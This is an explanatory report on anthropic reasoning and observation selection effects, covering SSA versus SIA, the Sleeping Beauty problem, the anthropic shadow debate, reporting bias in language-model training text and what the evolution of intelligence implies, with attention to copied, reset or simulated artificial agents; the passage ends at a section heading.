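# Anthropic reasoning for artificial agents: inherited selection effects, copies and simulations

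## Observation selection effects and beliefs about one's own position

Anthropic reasoning is the study of how to weigh evidence that only an observer who exists and is suitably placed could receive, and of how to reason when one is unsure which observer one is. Cosmologists and philosophers have worked out its standard rules since the 1970s, mostly with humans in mind, who live one life and remember a fair part of it. But a computer program's operators can copy it, stop it, restore it to an earlier state or feed it inputs from a simulated world, and each of these raises questions about evidence that humans rarely face.

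### The observer as filter

A selection effect arises when the method of gathering data excludes some cases. *Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom, 2002) illustrates this with a fishing net. Someone catches a hundred fish from a pond, all longer than six inches, and wonders whether the pond holds any smaller ones. If small fish slip through the mesh, the catch is no evidence either way, because it would look the same whether the pond had many small fish or none.

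An observation selection effect distorts evidence because only observers who exist, and who are suitably placed, can receive it. Sandberg's *Observer selection effects* uses ancestry as an example. Every living person descends from an unbroken chain of ancestors going back to single-celled organisms, all of whom lived long enough to reproduce. About 99.9% of all species have died out, yet this line survived at least five mass extinctions. Any living observer would find an unbroken chain, whether or not their line was unusually tough, so this record does not show that the line is tough or will continue to survive.

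Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first than under the second. Suppose the evidence is that all my ancestors survived long enough to reproduce, and the rival hypotheses are that my lineage was tough and that it was fragile but lucky. Given that I exist, the evidence has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so it is a mistake to treat it as favouring either. This calculation takes my existence for granted, and the two main rules of anthropic reasoning differ on whether my existence is itself evidence.

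Observation selection effects are largely separate from what psychologists call observer bias, where an experimenter who expects a drug to work scores the patients' progress too kindly. Blind scoring helps against that error of judgement, but a selection effect can arise even when the observer's judgement is sound. Sandberg's example of slow queues involves a bit of both. People feel that they always pick the slow queue, partly because they forget the short waits, which is psychology. But suppose someone picks at random every day between two queues, one of which takes twice as long as the other. On average, two thirds of their queueing time will be spent in the slow one, and a machine with a perfect record of its waits would get the same figure.

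The cosmologist Brandon Carter coined the term "anthropic principle" in 1974 and later regretted the choice because, as Bostrom points out, the reasoning concerns observers in general, not humans in particular. The term is also unrelated to the AI company Anthropic.

### Knowing the world without knowing one's place in it

A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) collects the standard examples, which show how someone can have a belief about what the world is like without the corresponding self-locating belief. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened the sack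 in his own cart only when he came to believe that he himself was making a mess.

David Lewis gave an extreme example in which two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is, and no further fact about the world would help, because they already know them all.

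Beliefs about one's own position are a problem for Bayesian conditionalization, the usual rule for learning from evidence. Under this rule, an agent who learns something adopts the probabilities it previously held conditional on that thing being true, so it never loses certainty in anything it was already certain of. Yet someone who is certain at 11:30 a.m. that it is not yet noon must give up that certainty half an hour later, even without any surprising discovery in between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is now general agreement that the rule needs to be amended or supplemented for such beliefs, and there are several competing proposals for how to do it.

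### Two rules for placing oneself

Bostrom starts with a case on which nearly everyone agrees. A hundred prisoners are in separate cells, and ninety of the cells are painted blue on the outside and ten red. The prisoners know this but cannot see the paint. Each should be 90% confident that his cell is blue. If they all bet on blue, ninety win, compared with about fifty if each tosses a coin to choose his bet. This reasoning holds even if the cells were not assigned at random, as long as each prisoner has no information that bears on the colour of his own cell.

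The self-sampling assumption (SSA) generalises this: reason as if you were a random member of the observers in your reference class who actually exist. The reference class is the set of observers among whom you treat yourself as a random member. The difficulty begins when rival hypotheses imply different numbers of observers. Let w be a hypothesis, P(w) its probability before you take account of your own position, N(w) the number of observers in the reference class if w is true, and n(w) the number of those who have exactly your evidence E. Then SSA amounts to

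P(w | E) ∝ P(w) × n(w) / N(w)

where ∝ means "in proportion to": work out the right-hand side for every hypothesis, then scale the results so that they add up to 1. What counts is the *fraction* of observers who are in your situation.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) goes by their *number*. As well as sampling yourself at random, you favour a hypothesis in proportion to how many observers in your situation it contains:

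P(w | E) ∝ P(w) × n(w)

Bostrom uses the name "SIA" slightly differently, for only the extra factor of N(w) that favours populous hypotheses. One may add this to SSA, and multiplying the SSA formula by N(w) gives the second formula. As steven0461 and Kaj_Sotala warn in *Observation Selection Effect*, many writers use "SIA" for the combination, and this report does so from here on. Once the hypothesis is fixed, both rules divide your credence (your degree of belief) equally among the observers in it who share your evidence.

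Because the first formula includes N(w), SSA gives no answer until we specify who belongs to the reference class. Bostrom gives an example in which this choice changes the answer. A machine tosses a fair coin. However it lands, the machine creates a man with a black beard in Room 1, and if it lands heads, the machine also puts a second thing in Room 2. Suppose you have seen your black beard and so know you are the man in Room 1. If the second thing would have been a man with a white beard, half the observers have your evidence on heads and all of them do on tails, so SSA gives heads a probability of 1/3. If it would have been a rock, which is not an observer, SSA gives 1/2. Chimpanzees and Neanderthals are harder to classify, and Bostrom's list of possible borderline cases includes superintelligent computers. SIA does not require this choice. Exactly one observer has your evidence whichever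 way the coin lands, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2 whatever the machine would have put in Room 2.

When observers may lose track of time, it helps to count observer-moments, which are short stretches of one observer's existence, instead of whole observers. Bostrom imagines a man with severe amnesia who spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another. At any point he should be 2/3 confident that he is in the first room, because two thirds of his observer-moments occur there. The length of a moment doesn't matter as long as all moments are equally long. Bostrom suggests measuring it in subjective time, meaning the amount of thought and experience that takes place, and concludes that the same mind would go through more observer-moments per second on a faster computer.

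### Sleeping Beauty

Most of the argument has centred on a problem that came out of game theory. Bostrom (2007) recounts that game theorists had already discussed similar cases of imperfect recall, in which an agent forgets something it knew earlier. An exchange between Adam Elga and David Lewis then introduced the problem to philosophers.

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday. They wake her on Monday, talk with her briefly and put her back to sleep. If a fair coin lands heads, she sleeps through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the plan in advance, but when she wakes she cannot tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin lands heads? How confident should she be if they then tell her that it is Monday?

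Both rules apply directly if we treat each awakening as an observer and SSA's reference class is all of Beauty's awakenings in the experiment. The weights below are the right-hand sides of the two formulas.

| | Weight of heads | Weight of tails | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA, on waking | 1/2 × 1 | 1/2 × 2 | 1/3 |
| SIA, knowing it is Monday | 1/2 × 1 | 1/2 × 1 | 1/2 |
| SSA, on waking | 1/2 × 1/1 | 1/2 × 2/2 | 1/2 |
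| SSA, knowing it is Monday | 1/2 × 1/1 | 1/2 × 1/2 | 2/3 |

Under SIA, Beauty's credence in heads starts at 1/3 because tails contains twice as many awakenings like her present one. Learning that it is Monday rules out one of the two tails awakenings and makes the odds even. Under SSA, she learns nothing about the coin from waking up, because every awakening fits her initial evidence whichever way the coin lands. Learning that it is Monday is then evidence for heads, since all her awakenings are on Monday if the coin landed heads, but only half are if it landed tails.

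Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, reaches the SIA figures without assuming SIA. Beauty might be in one of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, nothing would distinguish Monday from Tuesday for her, so she should give the two tails situations equal credence. Now suppose that the researchers toss the coin only on Monday night, which should make no difference to her answer. If she learned that it was Monday, she should give heads 1/2, because nobody would have tossed the fair coin yet. So she should also give heads-and-Monday and tails-and-Monday equal credence, and each of the three situations gets 1/3. A frequency argument supports the same answer, since a thousand runs would produce about 500 awakenings after heads and 1,000 after tails.

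The argument for 1/2 is that Beauty gave heads 1/2 on Sunday and already knew for certain that she would wake up, so waking up has taught her nothing about the coin. Elga grants that she has learned nothing new about the world, but replies that her own position in time is now relevant to the question, which it was not on Sunday, and that this can rationally change a belief. Those who side with Lewis must accept the last row of the table, where Beauty knows that it is Monday and that the coin has not yet been tossed, and is 2/3 sure that it will land heads. Another group, the double halfers, say 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday. To avoid Lewis's result, they must deny that Beauty should treat "it is Monday" as ordinary evidence, since the usual rule for updating on evidence would take her from 1/2 to 2/3.

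The result becomes odder as the number of possible people grows. In a case that Bostrom calls Quantum Joe, a man who is alone in the universe so far has a device with a one-in-ten chance of showing a zero. If it shows anything else, a machine makes ten thousand clones of him. If the reference class includes Joe and all his possible clones, SSA treats being first as extremely unlikely among 10,001 people but certain for a lone person, so Joe should be about 99.9% sure of a zero. Under SIA, he should be 10% sure, which matches the physical chance.

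SIA also has an awkward consequence when an agent does not know where it comes in the order of observers. In Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher thought experiment, physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories that are equally well supported so far. One implies a trillion trillion observers in the universe, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The philosopher tells the physicists not to bother with the deciding experiment, because SIA already makes the second theory a trillion times more probable. Bostrom takes this as a reason to reject SIA. Its defenders accept the conclusion or try to soften it, and reply that the alternatives have stranger results, such as Joe's near-certainty.

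Part of the disagreement over Beauty is about the reference class. If Beauty includes all her waking moments, including those on Sunday and Monday afternoon, Bostrom's calculation gives her a credence in heads of 2/5 when she wakes. If she also includes a great many observers outside the experiment, her credence approaches 1/3. Bostrom uses this to accommodate both camps, since a single run in an otherwise empty world supports 1/2, while a long series of actual runs, which supplies the outside observers, supports something close to 1/3. SSA by itself then no longer determines the answer.

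The debate continues. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, counts 1/3 as the majority view among published positions and adds his own argument for it. In his version, Beauty has a lucid dream on both mornings, whatever the coin does, and reasons in it as well as she does awake. Nothing in the dream connects the day with the coin, so heads-Monday, heads-Tuesday, tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday each get 1/4. Being woken then rules out heads-Tuesday and leaves the other three equally likely, at 1/3 each. Lewis's followers can object that the original Beauty does no reasoning in her sleep, so the dream changes the problem. That objection seems fair, but it leaves open why the dream should matter so much.

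### How an artificial agent's situation differs

In Elga's Sleeping Beauty problem, a drug returns Beauty's beliefs to the state they were in just before she first fell asleep. No such drug exists, but an operator can routinely do this to a program by saving its state to a file and loading the file later. Much of what is fanciful in the literature becomes ordinary when the observer is software. The differences from the human case fall into two groups, those in where the agent comes from and those in how it runs.

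Before an artificial agent could observe anything, its builders had to evolve, escape extinction and learn to make computers, whereas humans evolved without an earlier civilisation to make them. The agent also learns about the world largely through its builders' records. A language model, a program trained to predict text, learns from what people wrote down, and only people who lived long enough to write left any writing. A child also learns from books, but has years of direct experience to compare them with.

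The second group needs the notion of an instance, which is one running execution of a program or model, with its own inputs and working memory. Copying an instance produces two with the same memories up to that moment, and neither can tell from those memories which one it is. An instance paused on Friday and resumed on Monday has no gap in its memory, so it can't tell that a weekend has passed unless it can see a clock. An instance that has been reset is in Beauty's position on Tuesday, possibly after many earlier resets. A company can also run one model for many users at once, with each instance seeing only its own conversation. An instance may then be uncertain about which instance it is as well as when it is running. Finally, the surroundings may be simulated. A trainee pilot in a flight simulator remembers walking into the building, but a program has only the inputs and memories its operators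 give it, which may be the same in a test as in real use.

Humans face mild versions of some of these situations when they sleep, forget, or are deceived by other people. But the standard rules assume an observer for whom such situations are exceptions. What a copied or reset agent should believe depends on choices that humans could mostly leave open, such as which reference class to use.

Some of the questions that follow make sense only if the agent is conscious, such as whether two computers running the same program on the same inputs produce two streams of experience or one. Many of the others need no such assumption. Ackermans remarks that philosophers often apply the norms of Bayesian reasoning to agents that are never awake, such as artificial intelligence and teams of scientists. Bostrom leaves rocks out of the reference class partly because a rock cannot bet or be wrong. Programs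 can do both, so this reason does not exclude them. For example, a delivery robot that restarts from a backup with its clock wiped has to estimate whether it has already made today's round. Whether or not the robot is conscious, a bad estimate sends it out twice or not at all.

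## When an artificial observer inherits a human selection effect

A delivery robot that stands in queues is as subject to the slow-queue effect as a person, but a scheduling program that reads the logs of every queue in the city is not, because the logs cover fast and slow queues alike. The effect comes from how an observer gathers data, so anything that gathers data in the same way will share it. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues more generally that anthropic reasoning applies to any set of entities under selection, and criticises the literature for treating it as special to observers.

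An artificial agent shares a human selection effect when its existence or its data depends on the same filter. We can test for this by asking whether the agent would still exist, and hold the same data, if the filter had produced the opposite outcome. If both are true, it does not share the effect. The dependence can be partial, since a filter may make an agent less likely without ruling it out, and it can vary between kinds of event. The test shows only whether the agent and humans are subject to the same filter, not whether the filter distorts their estimates. People disagree about whether it does so for natural catastrophes.

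An AI built by humans inherits every selection effect that applied to its builders, including those on the evolution of intelligence. The earliest is that the universe must permit life. *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010) describes the consequence for cosmology. We live on a planet, whereas a place picked at random would almost certainly be in near-empty space. Scientists since Copernicus have tended to assume that we see the universe from an ordinary vantage point, and this assumption leads to false predictions if taken strictly. Cosmologists have to allow for this selection effect when they interpret their data, and so does an AI that analyses the same data. Even an AI running on a probe between the galaxies, where no human could live, would owe its existence to builders who needed a planet.

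### What the training text leaves out

A selection effect can shape a model's training data even when it has no bearing on whether the model exists. Suppose 200 sailors are shipwrecked. A hundred cling to the wreckage and ten of them live, while a hundred swim for the shore and fifty of them live. If every survivor writes a memoir, there will be sixty memoirs, each describing a choice that the sailor survived. Neither a human who read them nor a language model trained on them could work out from the memoirs that 90% of the sailors who clung to the wreckage died.

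Writers also choose what to mention. Gordon and Van Durme described this "reporting bias" in 2013, and *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats one of their examples: motorcycle crashes may be more common than plane crashes, but news text mentions plane crashes far more often. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) links the bias to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that people don't usually state the obvious in conversation. As a result, according to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), text contains too few mentions of likely events and too many of unlikely ones, which makes it harder for a model to tell the two apart. People who have to rely on other people's words can have the same difficulty. For example, blind people's beliefs about animals' colours fit the patchy information in what sighted people say about colour.

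Colour is a convenient test case because researchers can ask people what colour things are. *The World of an Octopus* did so and compared the answers with the colours mentioned in large collections of text. On nearly every measure, the text matched people's answers less well for objects with a single typical colour than for objects that come in several. Earlier studies had found that small models such as GPT-2 amplify reporting bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, for the typical colours of objects. They concluded that very large models can overcome some types of reporting bias, namely biases in how often words appear near each other.

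Other types are harder to overcome. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) studies models trained on captioned images and treats colour as one of the easier cases. The word "black" occurs in 3.2% of the captions in LAION, a large image dataset, and a model that has learned what black shoes look like can apply this to a black horse. Only about 0.2% of the data bears on temporal reasoning, and one example helps little with the next because the time before a game looks nothing like the time before an exam.

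Even with colour, training-data frequencies still matter in some recent small models. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) tested four models and found that an increase of one standard deviation in the imbalance of training frequencies multiplied the odds of a biased answer by 5.7 to 9.3. The imbalance still predicted individual errors poorly, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) offers a mathematical account of such errors. How often two things occur together in the training text acts as a prior probability, so a familiar answer can beat the correct one even when the prompt favours the correct one. *CogBias* (2026) compares this with the human tendency to overestimate the frequency of events that come easily to mind.

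The scientific literature has a filter closer to the one in the shipwreck example, since scientists mostly publish experiments that worked. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that a model trained on this literature acquires a picture of science in which most experiments succeed, and may misjudge which lines of research are promising. It cites work by Toniato and colleagues, who included failed chemical reactions in a language model's training and found that its predictions improved. This kind of gap can therefore be repaired if someone has recorded the failures. The gap left by people who died before they could write anything is harder to repair, and these studies don't measure it because they cover only what writers leave out.

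### The anthropic shadow

The most extreme filter of this kind is a catastrophe that kills everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this filter makes us underestimate natural risks. Nobody is left to record a history that ended in extinction, so survivors find fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate would predict. For example, we could never find traces of an object 100 kilometres across that hit Earth within the last million years, because we would not be here if one had. The absence of such traces therefore doesn't show that these impacts are extremely rare. Ćirković and colleagues call the range of events that nobody could find in their own past the anthropic shadow.

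Their simplest model concerns a single possible catastrophe. They have in mind something like the eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced humanity to about a thousand people. Let P be the prior probability that the catastrophe happened during some past interval, and Q the probability that humans survive if it does. If it does not happen, the model assumes that they survive for certain. Someone who exists today should then give the past catastrophe a probability of

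PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose a catastrophe has probability P = 0.5 and leaves survivors with probability Q = 0.1. Given that people still exist, the probability that it happened is 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. Imagine 2,000 Earths. The catastrophe strikes 1,000 of them and leaves survivors on 100, while the other 1,000 are unharmed. Of the 1,100 Earths that still have people, 100 have the catastrophe in their past.

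Ćirković and colleagues divide the prior probability by this figure to get an "overconfidence parameter", which here is 5.5. They take it to mean that the event is 5.5 times as probable as we would estimate. The parameter grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and they conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates, based on history, of how probable an event is if it would certainly have killed us all.

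They expect the shadow to affect hazards, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, that could have destroyed our species or its predecessors, that are still uncertain, and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Evidence from elsewhere is less affected. For example, astronomers can count supernovae in other galaxies whatever has happened on Earth. The Moon should also preserve a better record of impacts than Earth does, because it erodes much less. But in 2010 scientists could not date large numbers of lunar craters precisely, and most of the large ones came from an unusually violent period about 4 billion years ago.

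Some filters require a catastrophe to have happened. In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), Ćirković considers the impact that many scientists think killed the dinosaurs. Humans would have appeared when they did only if the object's size fell within a narrow range. An AI built by humans depends on that impact as much as humans do.

We can extend the model to an AI by adding the chance that the survivors go on to build one. This extension is an illustration with made-up figures and does not come from Ćirković and colleagues. Suppose people build an AI with probability 0.2 if there was no catastrophe and 0.1 if there was one, perhaps because rebuilding takes up their time and resources. Then 200 of the 1,000 unharmed Earths produce an AI, as do 10 of the 100 where people survived the catastrophe. An AI that knows only this should assign a probability of 10/210, or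 1/21, to a past catastrophe. Its filter is stricter than the human one because its builders had to survive the catastrophe and then recover well enough to build it.

If the two chances are equal, the AI's figure is 1/11, the same as for humans. If a catastrophe instead makes people more likely to build an AI, so that the chance is 0.1 without a catastrophe and 0.2 after one, the figure rises to 1/6. The AI can use the human formula with Q multiplied by the ratio of the second chance to the first. A human who knows that her civilisation has built an AI has the same evidence as the AI, so she should give the past catastrophe the same probability, such as 1/21 in the first case.

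Catastrophes that happen after the AI is built are different. Suppose all 2,000 Earths have a machine that can run without human help, and a catastrophe then strikes half of them. If the machines always survive, 1,000 of the 2,000 have the catastrophe in their past, and the probability stays at 1/2. Such a machine could find evidence of an event that killed every human, which no human could do. If the machines survive only half of the catastrophes, the probability falls to 500/1,500, or 1/3.

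A machine that would outlast humanity loses the human filter for later events but keeps it for events before it was built. It may also acquire filters of its own. For example, a solar storm that destroyed all electronics but left people alive would destroy the machine, so only people could study the storm afterwards.

### Is the shadow a bias?

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. He does not dispute that survivors who already know that P is 1/2 should assign a probability of 1/11 to an eruption in their past. But he thinks survivors normally know roughly how many eruptions there have been and want to estimate P from that.

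Thomas imagines a long series of generations on Earth. Before each generation, a supervolcano erupts with probability P, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack, who lives many generations in, knows Q and can see from the geological record how often eruptions have happened. Thomas argues that Jack should estimate P from the past frequency of eruptions, just as he would estimate the bias of a coin from a long series of tosses.

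His reason is that two effects cancel out. The first, which Ćirković and colleagues point to, is that whatever the true rate, survivors will tend to find fewer eruptions in their past than the rate would suggest, because histories with many eruptions usually end early. The second is that life's long survival is evidence that the rate is low. The table gives an example, with numbers that are not Thomas's. It compares eruption rates of 1/11 and 1/2 per period, given eleven periods with one eruption and Q = 0.1.

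| Evidence | Probability if P = 1/11 | Probability if P = 1/2 | Rate favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all eleven periods | 0.391 | 0.00139 | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 0.099 | 0.386 | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both | 0.0386 | 0.000537 | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

Someone who looked only at the second row would conclude that eruptions are probably much more frequent than the record suggests. The two rows together favour the lower rate by 72 to 1, which is exactly what we would get by ignoring the danger of extinction and treating the eruptions as heads in eleven tosses of a coin. The probability of k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal, is

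[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

Q appears only in the last factor, which does not contain P, so Q makes no difference when we compare values of P. Ćirković and colleagues' formula for a series of disasters also has the deadliness of the disasters in a separate factor. Thomas accuses them of base-rate neglect, which is updating on new evidence while forgetting how probable the hypothesis was beforehand, though he admits he finds their exact position hard to decipher.

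Thomas thinks we should count our survival as evidence. One could object that Jack could never have found a fatal eruption in his past, just as a net with a wide mesh could never have caught a small fish. Thomas replies that if someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, its wide mesh would be evidence that there were no small fish, even though it could not have caught any. We therefore have to consider all our evidence, including how we came to have that net, or how Jack came to be alive. The earlier argument that an unbroken line of ancestors is no evidence of toughness left this out, because it took one's own existence for granted.

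He supports this with the example of Jill, who lives on Mars and would have been safe whatever happened on Earth. She learns everything Jack knows about Earth's history but, unlike him, could have discovered that life there had ended. Given what they both know, the only relevant difference between them is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and neither fact is more likely on one value of P than on another. So if Jill can estimate P from the past frequency of eruptions, Jack can too. A machine that would outlast humanity is in Jill's position for catastrophes after it was built and in Jack's for earlier ones, so on this argument it can treat both parts of the record the same way.

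A critic might still worry that Jack will make bad decisions. In the comments on Rose's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), a forum post about Thomas's paper, Will Howard proposed a game in which the player repeatedly draws a ball from a jar, replacing it each time, and a red ball means extinction. After an unknown number of rounds, the player has to choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% risk of extinction. If 20% of the balls are red, another draw is the worse choice. But anyone who reaches this choice has never drawn a red ball, and after many rounds will think the jar is safe.

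Howard withdrew the objection after thinking further and simulating the game. Players with a dangerous jar are misled if they survive, but few do, and most long-term survivors have safer jars. I think the shadow is so tempting because, if we fix the true rate and look at the survivors, they do underestimate it on average. But a survivor does not know the true rate and must consider all the rates that might have produced the same record. Bayes's rule gives each rate the right weight if the prior was reasonable.

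### Whether SSA or SIA can bring it back

Thomas assumes that in ordinary cases our credences should match the known chances, whatever effect the outcome has on the number of observers. Some versions of anthropic reasoning reject this. Jessica Taylor's *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* works out what SSA and SIA imply about the Cold War. Suppose the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and these two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand. Suppose also that there is only one inhabited planet, and that each world that survives the Cold War has the same total population. Under either rule, an observer living afterwards should then favour the lower risk by 90 to 1, because the chances of survival are 90% and 1%.

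With more than one inhabited planet, SSA and SIA can give different answers. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Rose's post, considers two planets, each of which may go extinct after the first of two periods. The risk for each planet is either 50% or 10%, with both values equally likely at first. An observer in the second period should give the higher risk a probability of 0.357 under SIA and 0.385 under SSA, if the reference class includes all observers on both planets. Both figures are well below the initial 0.5, so survival is still evidence of safety. Another commenter, Trammell, attributes the gap to SSA's general tendency to favor hypotheses with fewer observers, known from the doomsday argument, and thinks it misleading to call the gap an anthropic shadow.

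SSA can produce a full shadow if a great many planets face the same risk and the reference class contains only observers who have reached our stage of history. Everyone in this class has survived, however large the risk, so survival is no longer evidence about the risk. Only the second row of the table above remains. Finnveden suggests a reference class of this kind but calls it "kind of a wild reference class to work with". SIA does not have this problem, because it also considers how many observers survive under each hypothesis.

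### The case for keeping the shadow

*A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin 2022, with two anonymous coauthors) defends the shadow. It predates Thomas's paper, so it mainly answers the SIA objection that we are more likely to be in a safer world because safer worlds produce more observers. Turchin and his coauthors reply that dangerous planets might be so much more common that most observers live on them anyway. For example, if life has a 1% chance of surviving on each of 10,000 planets and always survives on another ten, we would expect 100 inhabited planets of the first kind and ten of the second.

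This is correct, but it is not a reason to ignore our survival. Dangerous planets outnumber safe ones by 1,000 to 1 at the start but by only 10 to 1 among the survivors, so survival has shifted the odds by a factor of 100 in favour of safety, as Thomas would expect. That shift may still not be enough to overcome a pessimistic prior. Much the same applies to Turchin's suggestion that some hazards are unavoidable on any habitable planet. Large impacts may have created the Moon, brought water to Earth and cleared the way for mammals, and if life like ours needs such impacts, we should not expect to find ourselves on a planet without them. This would be good evidence about the rate of impacts, but it would come from astronomy and biology.

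Turchin also restricts the reference class to "qualified observers", who can understand the anthropic shadow and have existed in significant numbers for only about fifty years. This is his reply to Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who argued in 2019 that any bias is unlikely to be large if there were observers much earlier in human history. The restriction moves SSA towards the special reference class that produces a full shadow. An AI that can follow the argument would presumably qualify too. Turchin concedes that SIA is a strong argument against extreme versions of the shadow, but he thinks it leaves room for a weaker version, of perhaps one order of magnitude.

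His main concern is that the world may be more fragile than it looks. If we have survived by luck, some catastrophe may be long overdue, and a small human action could set it off. He worries most about runaway global warming, and also mentions particle colliders. Part of this concern does not depend on the shadow. If an experiment creates conditions that have never occurred in nature, a long history without disasters is little evidence that the experiment is safe, even if Thomas is right about natural risks.

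The dispute matters in practice because people who believe in the shadow may throw away useful evidence. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) estimated how often a region of the universe is sterilised by events such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything in its path. To avoid relying on our own survival, they used the fact that Earth formed fairly late. If such events were frequent, most observers would be on planets that formed early. By Thomas's account, this method implies with 95% confidence that the average time between such events is at least 2.5 billion years. Using the fact that none has reached us in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang gives a higher minimum of 4.5 billion years.

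### What this means for an artificial observer

If Thomas is right, an artificial observer has no bias to inherit here, and it should estimate the rate of eruptions or asteroid impacts from the same evidence and in the same way as a human geologist. Its stricter filter changes what it should expect to find in its past at a given rate. But once it knows how many eruptions there have been, it doesn't need to raise its estimate to account for the fact that its builders had to survive them.

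If Turchin is right, an AI inherits the human anthropic shadow for everything that happened before it was built, and the effect is stronger if catastrophes also make AIs harder to build. The AI should then suspect that natural hazards are more frequent than the record suggests, perhaps by a factor of ten, and leave wide safety margins around anything untried. On the historical record, I find Thomas's argument more convincing. Turchin's remaining case depends on either pessimistic priors, which need their own evidence, or an unusually narrow reference class.

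Neither view removes the selection effects in training text. In Thomas's argument, Jack knows the true number of eruptions, but a model that learns about crashes from the news has no such count. Its training text will contain far too much about plane crashes and too little about motorcycle crashes, and to correct for this it needs either proper accident statistics or some information about how newspapers choose stories.

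## What the evolution of intelligence tells an evolved observer and a built one

Neither humans nor the AIs they build would exist if intelligence had not evolved on Earth. This selection effect is relevant to an old argument that engineers should be able to produce human intelligence because evolution did so without foresight. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this argument in the 1970s and drew a comparison with flight, since birds, bats and insects flew long before people did. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a version in 2010, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still lists it as a common argument.

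### The argument and its premises

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set the argument out step by step:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, it was not hard for evolution to do so.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, engineers should not find it extremely difficult to build a machine with human-level intelligence.
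4. If engineers do not find it extremely difficult, they will probably succeed before too long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before too long.

They call a system "human-level" if it at least matches humans in virtually every domain. They accept premise 1 and are willing to grant premise 4. Premise 3 needs support from outside the argument, and Shulman offers some in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* People have less time than evolution, which tries random changes across huge populations, but they have theories and can plan. They have achieved supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which evolution has not. If this advantage extends to intelligence, creating it is at most as hard for engineers as it was for evolution.

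Another version of the argument replaces premise 3 with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to rerun evolution. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within one year could take up to 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10^16. A cleverer search would need far less computation, but they could not say whether it would save five orders of magnitude or twenty-five. Both versions also depend on premise 2, which is where the selection effect applies.

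### What every civilisation finds

Suppose that intelligence evolves easily and appears on most planets with life, or that it is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one such planet in 10^1000. Either way, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, every evolved civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. A civilisation therefore cannot infer from this discovery which hypothesis is true.

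The same objection does not apply to most other products of evolution. If echolocation were very hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it. Shulman and Bostrom consider two hypotheses with equal prior probability, that echolocation exists on 1% of planets with observers and that it exists on 100%. Under SSA, finding it on Earth favours the higher figure by 100 to 1. For intelligence, if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, the fraction who find that they evolved is 1 on both hypotheses, so the odds do not change.

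The answer depends on the reference class. If it includes every animal with a nervous system, being human strongly favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because hardly any of those animals would have human-level intelligence if it were hard to evolve. The objection also assumes an enormous universe. The observable part has roughly 10^24 stars. If nothing lay beyond it, a chance of one in 10^1000 per planet would almost certainly leave the universe with no civilisations, so our existence would be strong evidence against so low a chance. Our existence would not count against a chance of one in 10^20 in this way, because civilisations would still be likely to arise somewhere.

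As in the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment, SIA weights hypotheses by the number of observers they predict, so it favours easy evolution by about 10^1000 to 1. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if other evidence made the hard hypothesis a trillion trillion times more probable, someone who accepts SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard hypothesis is false.

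However, SIA counts only observers who see what we see, so it does not favour the easiest possible evolution of intelligence. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, few civilisations would find that theirs had taken 4.5 billion years. If intelligence were common, aliens might have settled Earth before we evolved. Simulated observers also complicate the count, since a few civilisations could run enormous numbers of them. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under SIA, the evolution of intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but nowhere near as rare as one in 10^1000. They suspect that many people will dislike drawing so strong a conclusion from so little biological evidence.

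### Octopuses and crows

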